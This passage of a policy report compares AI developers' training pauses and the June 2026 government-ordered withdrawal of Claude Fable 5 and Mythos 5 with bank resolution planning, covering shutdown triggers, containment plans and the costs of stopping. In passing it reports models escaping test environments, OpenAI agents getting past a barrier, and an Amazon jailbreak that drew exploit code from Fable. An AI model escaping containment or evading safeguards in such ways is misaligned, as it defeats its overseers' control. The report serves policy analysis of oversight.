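A pause also takes staff time. The Russian magazine *Profile* reports that dozens of specialists had moved to safety projects in recent months and that more than 100 others were moving. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious the issues were, one can't tell whether its model weights are now much harder to steal.

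### What rivals released in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an outside index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said he saw early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Freedom Bunker quotes a reaction that contrasted Google's progress with Amodei's appeal to the government to stop such progress.

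These releases are weaker evidence of a penalty than they seem. Anthropic's models on sale in November came from earlier training runs, so a pretraining run that started late could not have affected how they compared with Google's. If Google gains from the delay, the gain will show up around when Anthropic's next model would otherwise have come out.

Cheaper competitors may matter more. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate from Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and six weeks is about a third of that lead. Open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, but a company that charges a high price for its newest model has a lot to lose if the gap narrows.

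On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they did not offer to match Anthropic's delay. This is roughly what one would expect if each company wants all of them to slow down but hesitates to go first.

### One delay, two audiences

Anthropic told investors about the delay five weeks before Amodei publicly presented it as a safety measure, and the accounts differ in several ways.

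| | Stock market filing, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, and longer if progress is unsatisfactory |
| Purpose | Guard against theft of model weights and intellectual property | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
| Consequence | Possible loss of revenue and of ground to rivals | A substantial sacrifice in a close race |
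| Connection to incidents | Separately disclosed that models had escaped from test environments | No incident prompted the delay |

The lengths are compatible. NDTV's headline that Anthropic had halted training is less accurate, because the company postponed a run that had not started.

The purposes differ more. Protecting weights from theft serves the public, because a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, as investors in any industry would want. Citing alignment as well makes the delay look more like a safety measure and less like ordinary corporate security. Anthropic may have left alignment out of the risk factor only because that passage was about theft. Outsiders could judge better if the company published the standard it was trying to reach.

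Lawyers write a risk section partly to protect the company from later investor lawsuits, so they have a reason to list every possible loss. CBS News cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Amodei also had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, since he wanted other companies and Congress to follow. Neither document is therefore strong evidence that the delay was costly. thezvi, however, read the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and concluded that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Five weeks later, Amodei presented a short delay that Anthropic had chosen on its own.

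A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so a prospectus offers one assurance that an essay lacks. For this reason, Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of the delay, accepts that Anthropic really moved something.

### The share price on 30 November

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 that day, up $14.57, or 15.9%. The evidence is much too tangled to show that investors reward safety, or even that they don't punish a pause.

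Anyone who had read the filing, or press reports of it, knew about the delay before the shares started trading on 19 November. The new information was mainly the delay's probable length, the 14-day rule and the proposals for Congress. Investors might have liked some of these without liking the delay itself, for instance if they expected regulation to hold back Anthropic's competitors.

The shares had also been recovering from a slide before Amodei published anything. According to *Profile*, they sold at $83 in the listing and fell to $73.85 on 25 November. Subtracting Monday's gain from that day's closing price gives a close of $91.88 the previous Friday, about 24% above the November low.

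Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds track, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. These funds have to buy a newly added share whatever they think of the company. The gain was about 7% in the morning and 11.4% shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, and it grew by another 4.5 percentage points before the close. Late buying by index funds would produce that pattern, but so would other things.

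Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. People had been speculating that leading AI models had made mathematical breakthroughs that could undermine some encryption, and some buyers may have been betting on that. One day of trading, with an index purchase, an expected announcement and a rebound already under way, can't show how investors price a pause, but it does make it hard to argue that they saw this one as a disaster.

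### Why a bank would have kept quiet

A bank that starts carrying out its recovery plan has good reason to keep quiet about it. Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and would issue new shares, both ordinary ways for a bank to repair its finances, and the next day its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The British lender Northern Rock suffered a run in September 2007 after the BBC reported that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support.

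The law allows some of this secrecy. Listed companies in the EU normally have to publish important information promptly, but the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 lets a bank delay disclosing a temporary shortage of cash if the news could endanger financial stability and the regulator agrees. During the 2008 crisis the Bank of England lent up to £61.6 billion to Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, another large British bank, and revealed this only in November 2009. A bank that wants to sell shares has to tell the market, but it can try to line up buyers first.

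Anthropic could publish an essay about its delay in pretraining because, unlike a bank, it has no depositors who might withdraw their money. Its customers pay for a service, and a delay leaves the models they use unchanged. News of it might even reassure clients who worry about security. The publicity was also useful to Anthropic, which wants to recruit people who care about safety and wants Congress to pass a similar rule.

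This difference makes AI pauses easier to supervise in one respect. A regulator could require a developer to announce when a pause starts, what it covers and when it ends, whereas the same rule for banks might cause runs. But a developer can gain from announcing a pause even if it gives up little, so outsiders have more reason to ask for proof.

There would be exceptions. A developer that announced a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale might scare off customers and attract attackers. Rivals learn something about a company's position even from a training pause, and that can matter in a race.

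### Who could check the dates

Tech Trenches' main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Tech Trenches had dismissed Anthropic's earlier promise to slow down if every rival did as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The new promise doesn't depend on rivals, but the company can still end the delay when it likes.

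A sceptic can also explain the delay without any safety motive. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time and chips on later stages of training anyway. METR's finding that three unreleased models had recently finished training makes this plausible. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that Anthropic lied, but an employee would have nothing to expose if the delay was real and happened to suit the company's schedule.

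The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and which as improving capabilities, and some work does both. According to Tech Trenches, the essay gives no sign that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used a new model. Amodei wants a law because he thinks companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and that applies equally to his own company's rule.

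Outside evaluators could remove much of this doubt. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators whose access is similar to an employee's. They could presumably tell when a frontier training run starts, because it occupies an enormous number of chips for weeks. Anthropic would have to ask them to check for this and let them publish what they find, but it redacted much of METR's autumn report.

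### Motives on both sides

Tech Trenches also thinks that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and financing. The company released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and the November essay came eleven days after the listing. Tech Trenches admits it has no proof that anyone timed them this way. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many releases and financial events in 2026 that an essay on almost any date would have been close to one.

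The complaint that Amodei's rules would favour incumbents is stronger, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford to comply with them far more easily than a newcomer. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days an Anthropic policy official promised to change that part. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that by 30 November Amodei wanted any federal law to be mostly a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic may have told legislators and the public different things, or it may have changed its mind under criticism. Either way, the later position is better for safety, and it would also expose Anthropic to stricter rules.

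Amodei defends a short delay but not a full stop, which he fears would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this reasoning with hypothetical odds, in which fast development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it but only 60% if anyone else in the race does. On that assumption, stopping alone would let a developer with worse odds take the lead, so Anthropic should slow down only as far as it can without losing its place in the race.

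The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but every developer can believe that it is the one with the 80%. Amodei also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That stopping point depends on what Anthropic's own leaders believe, whereas a regulator can close a bank at a fixed capital ratio whatever its directors believe. Amodei doesn't describe what evidence would change the leaders' minds.

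### A small and selective sample

These four pauses at two companies can't show how often AI developers pause, because they include only the pauses that companies chose to make public. A developer that paused quietly, or that found a serious problem and carried on, would not appear in this record.

These cases also don't show whether pausing made anyone safer. Nobody knows what would have happened if training had continued, and the companies have mostly published evidence of what they did, such as moving staff or fixing flaws. The second OpenAI pause gives some reason to doubt that the first one helped, because OpenAI's agents got past another barrier only a few weeks after training resumed. But the new monitoring may have been what caught them.

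Judging by the public accounts, none of the four pauses followed a trigger fixed in advance. Incidents or failed tests led to three of them, and in the fourth Anthropic raised its standard and then acknowledged that it did not yet meet it. Both companies were among the leaders when they stopped and could raise huge sums from investors, so their choices are little evidence of how a developer would act if it were short of cash or had a rival only days behind. Pauses that take a working product away from customers who rely on it would most need a plan, and none of the four did that.

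## Case report: the ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two working models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from customers. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and it stayed offline for more than two weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The episode resembles a bank resolution weekend much more than companies' voluntary pauses do, because a public authority stepped in on a Friday evening and customers wanted their service back quickly. Much of the detail comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other on important points.

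### From the release to the blackout

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) diverted requests that looked like hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

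That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a way to get round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

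Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The 90 minutes were therefore a deadline for acting voluntarily, which would have passed almost three hours before the letter came. Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to comply with the order in the letter.

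Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everybody off. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a call that night, in which Amodei told Lutnick that the order would take the models offline and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

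Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. The same official said that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, while the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, wanted further fixes. The models became available again in stages.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
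|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

### Two accounts of the danger

The administration argued that Fable and Mythos had hacking abilities no other model matched. An official told Axios that models below that level were not a national security threat. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He did not tell the committee what the evaluation had found.

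Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order, because it had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off that customer without needing a threat. This dispute helps to explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A way to bypass Fable's safeguards would have given Mythos 5 users very little, because they already had the model with fewer safeguards.

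Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed nothing special. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it tested eight less capable models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and that all eight could produce the exploit from Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. The tests show that the tasks in the report were easy. They are weaker evidence that the same jailbreak could not have unlocked harder tasks, although Anthropic says it did not.

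CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is unclear. Anthropic says the agency's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, while the US official says the agency rejected the first round of fixes. Both accounts could be true if the agency held this model to a higher standard than any other.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi argues that there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down and that the White House needs the power to demand a model's withdrawal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, it objected that the government had not followed a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

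### An export rule in place of a resolution law

When a British or European authority takes over a bank, it uses a law written for failing banks. That law sets the tests the authority must meet and the compensation it may owe. Lutnick also had a legal power, but he used it for a purpose its drafters had not planned for.

He sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but his restrictions applied to foreign nationals of every country. He also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology.

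A more serious doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer in Paris sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it has said that a technology is not released just because someone could access it. The government's best counterargument is probably that users can distill a model by training a new one on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

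The letter also faced few procedural checks. Kessler said such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as licence applications do. An executive order from earlier in June had set up only a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release, and Perez notes that it explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Anthropic complied without going to court. A customer sued, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

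### What each side had prepared

Anthropic already had the ability to switch off a model worldwide within an evening without disrupting the rest of its business. All its other models kept running, so in that respect the service had the separability that bank planners look for.

The order required Anthropic to separate its users by nationality, which it could not do. British banks must be able to produce, within 24 hours, a file showing how much of each depositor's money is insured, so the authorities know who gets what when a bank fails. Anthropic had no such record of its users' nationality. The earlier threat of export controls had given it some warning, but checking the citizenship of a very large public user base in two weeks would have been extremely difficult, and many users would have resented it.

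Access to Mythos 5 was easier to divide because its customers were known organisations. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick attached a list of those allowed to use it and also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The 12 June order had never stopped Anthropic's American staff from using either model, so a government worried about what a model might do inside the company would have needed a different order.

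Neither side had a plan for the decision itself. TechCentral reports that Anthropic complained the negotiation had no rules, protocol or playbook. Officials knew which procedures were available before Silicon Valley Bank's British arm failed. In June, Anthropic and the government had to work out what counted as a serious jailbreak and which agencies had to approve the repair while the models were already withdrawn.

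Communication with the public was also mostly improvised. When the Bank of England announced its plans for Silicon Valley Bank's British arm, it said that payments would stop and told depositors how much insurance they could expect. Lutnick's letter was private and, according to News Times, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Customers heard the news from Anthropic, which apologised, called the order a misunderstanding and could not say when the models would return. For the next two weeks, anonymous officials and company sources argued in the press. The managers of a failed bank can't run a public campaign against the authority that has replaced them, but Anthropic's managers were still in charge of the company.

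### The terms of the return

Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice", and nobody published the standard that Anthropic had to meet. Perez calls the staged return a structured reopening, and it did depend on evidence at each stage. But a company can't plan for conditions that officials decide during the process. Even the partial approval of 26 June let Lutnick change the list of permitted users at any time.

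The main repair was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the jailbreak in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable passes each blocked request to the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests had found could spot the same flaws and write the same exploit. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the new safeguard made little difference to security, and customers lost Fable for more than two weeks to get it. The repair mattered more if officials were right that the jailbreak gave access to abilities that only Fable and Mythos had.

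The beginnings of a plan emerged after the withdrawal. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scale that scores jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a weapon and how easily others can find them. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models. The scale could work as a trigger if companies and agencies agreed beforehand which score justified a withdrawal, but the June proposal did not specify one. The government kept its export powers, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

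### Customers who lost access

There is little evidence of what customers did during the suspension. The easiest fallback was Opus 4.8, which customers could still use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) advised firms to find internal tools that called the withdrawn models and to reroute or disable those tools. Some firms might not have known they were using Fable, because their software automatically adopted the newest model.

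The best-documented complaint comes from Legion, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers and employs Canadian developers. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" and that it could never regain the lost ground. This is probably overstated, since Legion had used Fable for three days at most and could have gone back to an older model. A company seeking an emergency court order also has to claim irreparable harm.

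The Glasswing partners may have suffered more, though with less publicity. The programme's first members were technology and financial companies whose systems support critical infrastructure, and they used Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Axios reported that the withdrawal also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Partners could presumably return to the earlier Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. No one has published figures on how much defensive work stopped.

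Subscribers regained some of the access they lost during the suspension. Anthropic had planned to include Fable in its paid plans only until 22 June, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), so the suspension took up most of that period. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance.

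### Whether the customers left

Evidence that customers moved to rivals, as commentators had expected, is mixed. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, says it would be a wild overstatement to claim that everyone switched, although companies began to take models they could run themselves more seriously. The legal AI company Harvey, for example, tested having an open-weight Chinese model do the work while Anthropic's Opus advised it. Z.ai (Zhipu), which develops that family of models, had released a new version on 16 June, four days after the order.

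*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. The slowdown is hard to see in the company's accounts because second-quarter revenue rose by 144%. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-5.6 in July, but Fable was back by then and GPT-5.6 was much cheaper, so the jump can be explained without the suspension.

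Other developers kept selling their existing models during the withdrawal, but OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, the strongest new rival model, at the administration's request. It did so under protest and released the model in July. The order therefore put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than if the government had restricted Anthropic alone. Chinese developers faced no such delay.

### No failure and no casualties

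No financial indicator would have led a bank regulator to intervene at Anthropic. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan call the controls an existential threat to the company. A permanent ban on new models might have been one, but Anthropic had well over $100 billion in cash and investments that month, so losing two models for a few weeks could not have bankrupted it.

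Nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic said it had not heard of any jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result, and the government based its case on what might happen. European bank authorities can also act on a forecast, but only after an official finding. The proposed Kill Switch Act would not have authorised this stop, because it requires an incident to have already happened.

The case is a poor guide to withdrawing a model that people have relied on for years. Customers had had almost no time to build Fable into anything important, and its predecessor was still running. Even in July, with Fable back on sale, it accounted for at most 8.3% of spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8, according to estimates by the payments company Ramp based on the bills of 70,000 businesses (Willison 2026). An overnight order to switch off Opus 4.8 would be a much harder test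 for a hospital that used it to triage patients or a bank that used it to check payments.

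## Reviews of existing plans: which features of living wills still transfer

Anthropic switched off two models in a single evening in June 2026. Two months later, it tied with Meta for last in a review of what five AI companies had published about containing a dangerous model. These results are compatible because the review covered only written plans, not the ability to switch models off.

In its review, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, looked for containment plans, which are protocols written in advance for when a model tries to get round human control. Such a plan is close to a living will for a single model. According to Inc. Russia, it should set out which access rights the company would revoke, who could keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when the company would switch it off.

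Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) reports that Guidelight graded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on six practices from its own standard. The practices include recording and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work when the number of flagged actions rises, and having independent reviewers check the controls. OpenAI got the top score, 3 out of 5. Guidelight concluded from the public evidence that the companies had few protocols ready for an emergency.

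The ranking is less informative than the general finding. OpenAI earned its score because it had halted work after safety incidents, so a company with no incidents would have had fewer chances to score. Guidelight also published its review before Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause on 31 August. Some companies may have unpublished plans. A Google spokesperson said the review did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending work or taking the model offline, and had already used it.

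METR's comparison of safety frameworks covers more companies. In the December 2025 edition, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six do both (Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's, G42's and Microsoft's), and Cohere's does neither. The count for development may be lower now, since Anthropic has rewritten its policy. These clauses mostly cover models whose dangerous abilities appear before their safeguards are ready. Perez found that none of the three leading policies provides for a model that is already running, when customers would most need a plan.

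### Nine features and a verdict on each

The table lists eight features of living wills and one that AI plans need more than bank plans do.

| Feature | In a bank | For an AI developer | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of triggers | Falling capital and cash start successive steps | Dangerous abilities, incidents and unexplained alerts start successive steps | Changed. The ladder carries over, the financial numbers don't |
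| Named decision-makers | The board, then the resolution authority | Staff on call, then executives, then a court or public official | Whole inside the company. Outsiders need new legal powers |
| Critical functions and fallbacks | The bank lists services that outsiders can't do without | Developer and customers share the listing and test replacements | Changed |
| Separability | Authorities can sell or keep parts of the bank | The developer can cut off one agent, customer or model | Changed. Fails for published weights |
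| Money set aside | Debt that absorbs losses | Cash for contracts, customers and guarding the weights | Bail-in debt not at all, a cash reserve changed |
| Review with power to reject | Regulators can order changes and ultimately a break-up | Regulators could block the next release | Whole, once a law provides for it |
| Rehearsal | Banks and authorities run drills | Developers and authorities run timed shutdowns | Whole |
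| Public summary | Part of the plan is public | The stopping rules are public, security details are not | Changed |
| Restart conditions | Hardly needed, since the bank reopens on Monday | A test, a judge and a date | New |

### Triggers that count back from the stop

American living wills contain a kind of trigger that the simple capital ratios lack. The largest banking groups estimate how much capital and cash they would need to carry out their plans, so that they can act while they still have that much. A group with $60 billion in cash that is losing $5 billion a day would run out in twelve days. If it would need $25 billion to keep its subsidiaries running while the parent goes through bankruptcy, it has to file within seven.

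Gould (2026), the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, says in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* that these estimates could well help determine when and how a big American group enters bankruptcy. He means this as a criticism. Banks used to hire him to check such models, and he found that they depended heavily on assumptions and were less rigorous than other financial models.

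An AI developer could count back in the same way, with time in place of money. If a model in training will probably reach a capability threshold in eight weeks, and the company needs three weeks to build an isolated environment and restrict staff access, it has to decide by week five. Gould's objection would apply even more strongly here, because a forecast built on readings as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be off by a month. The developer would need a wide margin, so it would sometimes stop much earlier than necessary.

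At lower levels of escalation, AI companies may be able to act faster than banks. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI is building monitoring systems with tiered responses to misbehaving models, and that it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Under its current rule, the work already stops if staff are still unsure about an alert after 30 minutes.

European recovery indicators only oblige a bank's managers to decide whether to act. A stricter trigger makes sense for an AI agent, because pausing one agent causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, while a bank that announces emergency measures may start a run.

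### Who may order a stop: the letters to California

A bank's board makes the decisions until the resolution authority takes over. An AI developer can copy the first part of this arrangement now by naming the people, and their deputies, who may halt a training run at any hour without calling the chief executive. Handing control to an outside authority requires a law. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both told Governor Newsom what California's law should contain.

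Anthropic's letter of 15 October compares its preferred mechanism to a circuit breaker, which cuts power to one faulty circuit and leaves the rest on. Monitoring systems would detect a problem and respond at the level where it arose, whether that was a single agent, a customer, a deployment environment or the whole model. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the company sees a reason to withdraw an entire model only in extreme situations. The company agrees that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly. But it argues that a law focused only on shutdown could give false comfort, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (2026).

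OpenAI's letter of 20 October also wants a response that fits the problem, so the companies differ little about the engineering.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on what should happen when a developer won't act. Anthropic would let the state's attorney general go to court, acting on reports from independent evaluators. OpenAI would make shutdown mechanisms compulsory but did not propose giving any government the power to block a model. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that failed to use its shutdown mechanism would presumably be breaking the law, but someone would have to prove that afterwards, perhaps after the harm. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, thinks independent overseers should examine a developer's inaction as well as its actions. OpenAI's plan should be judged by that standard, and as reported it includes no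 quick way to meet it.

The letters also propose different inspectors. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would have access comparable to that of a bank's external auditors. Developers would pay into a state-run fund, and officials would grade the evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks. The officials could then assign a well-rated evaluator by lot or rotation. Under OpenAI's proposal, auditors would check every year that a company had followed its own rules, and technical evaluators would test models whenever serious risks appeared. A state could combine the two proposals.

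On 18 November, Newsom's panel of four experts made recommendations that went further than either company. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that they would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The legislature could not take up new bills until 7 December.

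Bank law is closer to the panel's position than to Anthropic's. The Bank of England acts over a weekend, and creditors can sue later. The reasoning carries over fairly well to AI, because a mistaken delay could kill people, while a mistaken shutdown mostly costs money that a court can order the state to repay. The best argument for requiring a judge's approval first is the June withdrawal, when officials stopped two models on disputed evidence and without a published standard. A law could combine the two approaches by letting an official order a stop for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

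### Finding out who depends on the model

A bank knows which of its services are critical because it runs them, and it can count its payment accounts and cash machines. An AI developer sees requests but often can't tell whether a hospital or a student sent them, and many customers reach its models through other companies' software. The developer therefore can't write an inventory of critical uses by itself, and *The AI Resilience Gap* assigns this task to the customers.

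It seems better to split the work between Anthropic and a public authority. Anthropic could ask its roughly 11,900 largest customers which of them use its models for something whose sudden loss would harm other people. The list would miss some important users, because a small water company, for example, may spend little on the models. A public authority could fill some of these gaps by asking hospitals, utilities and banks the same question.

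Each entry on the list then needs a tested fallback. In June, Fable's users could go back to Opus 4.8. Customers that rely on that older model need a fallback too, and if the trouble affects all of one developer's models, it has to come from another company. The fallback also has to work when thousands of other customers switch on the same afternoon. One customer's test can't show whether the other company has enough chips for everyone, so this part of the plan needs someone who can see the whole market.

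Separability serves a different purpose in the two industries. American regulators have pushed big banks to simplify their legal structures so that an authority can sell or wind up the pieces. An AI developer needs to be able to cut off the dangerous part without losing the rest, and Anthropic's circuit breaker is meant for this. Separability works for agents, customers and models. It did not work for nationality in June, and it does not affect copies of published weights on other people's machines.

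Gould complains that planning for failure now shapes how healthy banks run their daily business. Planning for shutdown would affect AI companies in the same way. Keeping test environments apart from the internet, or limiting which staff can use a new model, slows ordinary work every day to prepare for an emergency that may never come. The break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test environment, suggests that these precautions are worth the delay for the most capable models. They may not be worth it for a company whose models are a year behind.

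### What a long stop would cost

Smith describes the bail-in debt of Britain's largest banks as self-insurance. Such debt would be of little use to a developer that has stopped for safety reasons. The developer would need cash to pay its computing bills while sales are down, and cancelling a debt brings in no cash.

Before Anthropic listed its shares, reports put its computing commitments at $518 billion, and Common Dreams wrote that the company could not cancel about 80% of them. That would be about $414 billion, more than three times its cash and short-term investments. The later total of about $895 billion includes leases and may not cover the same contracts, so the 80% might not apply to it, but it gives a range. The table assumes that all sales stop, that payments fall evenly within each period and that the company pays only for computing.

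| Length of a complete stop | Payments due under all contracts | Payments due if Anthropic can cancel a fifth | Share of its $131.9bn in cash and investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $8bn | $6.5bn | 5–6% |
| Six months | $35bn | $28bn | 21–27% |
| One year | $70bn | $56bn | 42–53% |
| Two years | $186bn | $149bn | 113–141% |

If Anthropic could cancel a fifth of the contracts without penalty, its money would last about 22 months instead of about 18. The jump in the second year comes from the contracts, whose annual payments rise steeply after the first year. Anthropic might therefore be able to afford a stop in 2026 but not in 2028, unless its cash grows at the same rate. Pausing only training would cost much less, because customers would keep paying and the company could use some of the idle chips to serve them.

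A regulator could require a developer to hold, for example, six months of computing payments in reserve. For Anthropic that would be $35 billion. The company already has the money, so the rule would mainly stop it from spending the reserve on more chips. The reserve would need legal protection from creditors, or it would become part of the bankruptcy estate just when the money was needed to guard the weights. It should probably pay first for security and monitoring staff, then for help for customers who have to move.

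Smaller developers couldn't set aside much. Britain had a similar problem with smaller banks, and since 2025 its deposit insurance scheme has been able to help recapitalise a small failed bank and recover the money from the industry afterwards. A similar pool for AI would make a stopped developer's rivals pay part of the cost, offsetting a little of what they gain from the shutdown. It would also tempt careless companies to let the others pay, so contributions would have to rise with risk, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

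Better contracts might do more than a reserve. A developer could ask its suppliers for the right to suspend payments if it stops for safety reasons. Suppliers would charge for this, but while chips are scarce they could rent the idle ones to somebody else. Without such a clause, the developer might have to keep paying even if a government ordered the shutdown. Contracts often excuse a company from doing what the law forbids, but a shutdown order would not forbid paying for idle chips.

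### Securing the freedom to stop before selling shares

There is a good argument for settling these matters before a developer lists its shares, because listing adds many people who can object. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which lets holders of at least 2% of the shares sue over how the directors balance profit against other interests. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $2 trillion, listing therefore lowers the stake needed to sue from $40 billion to $2 million.

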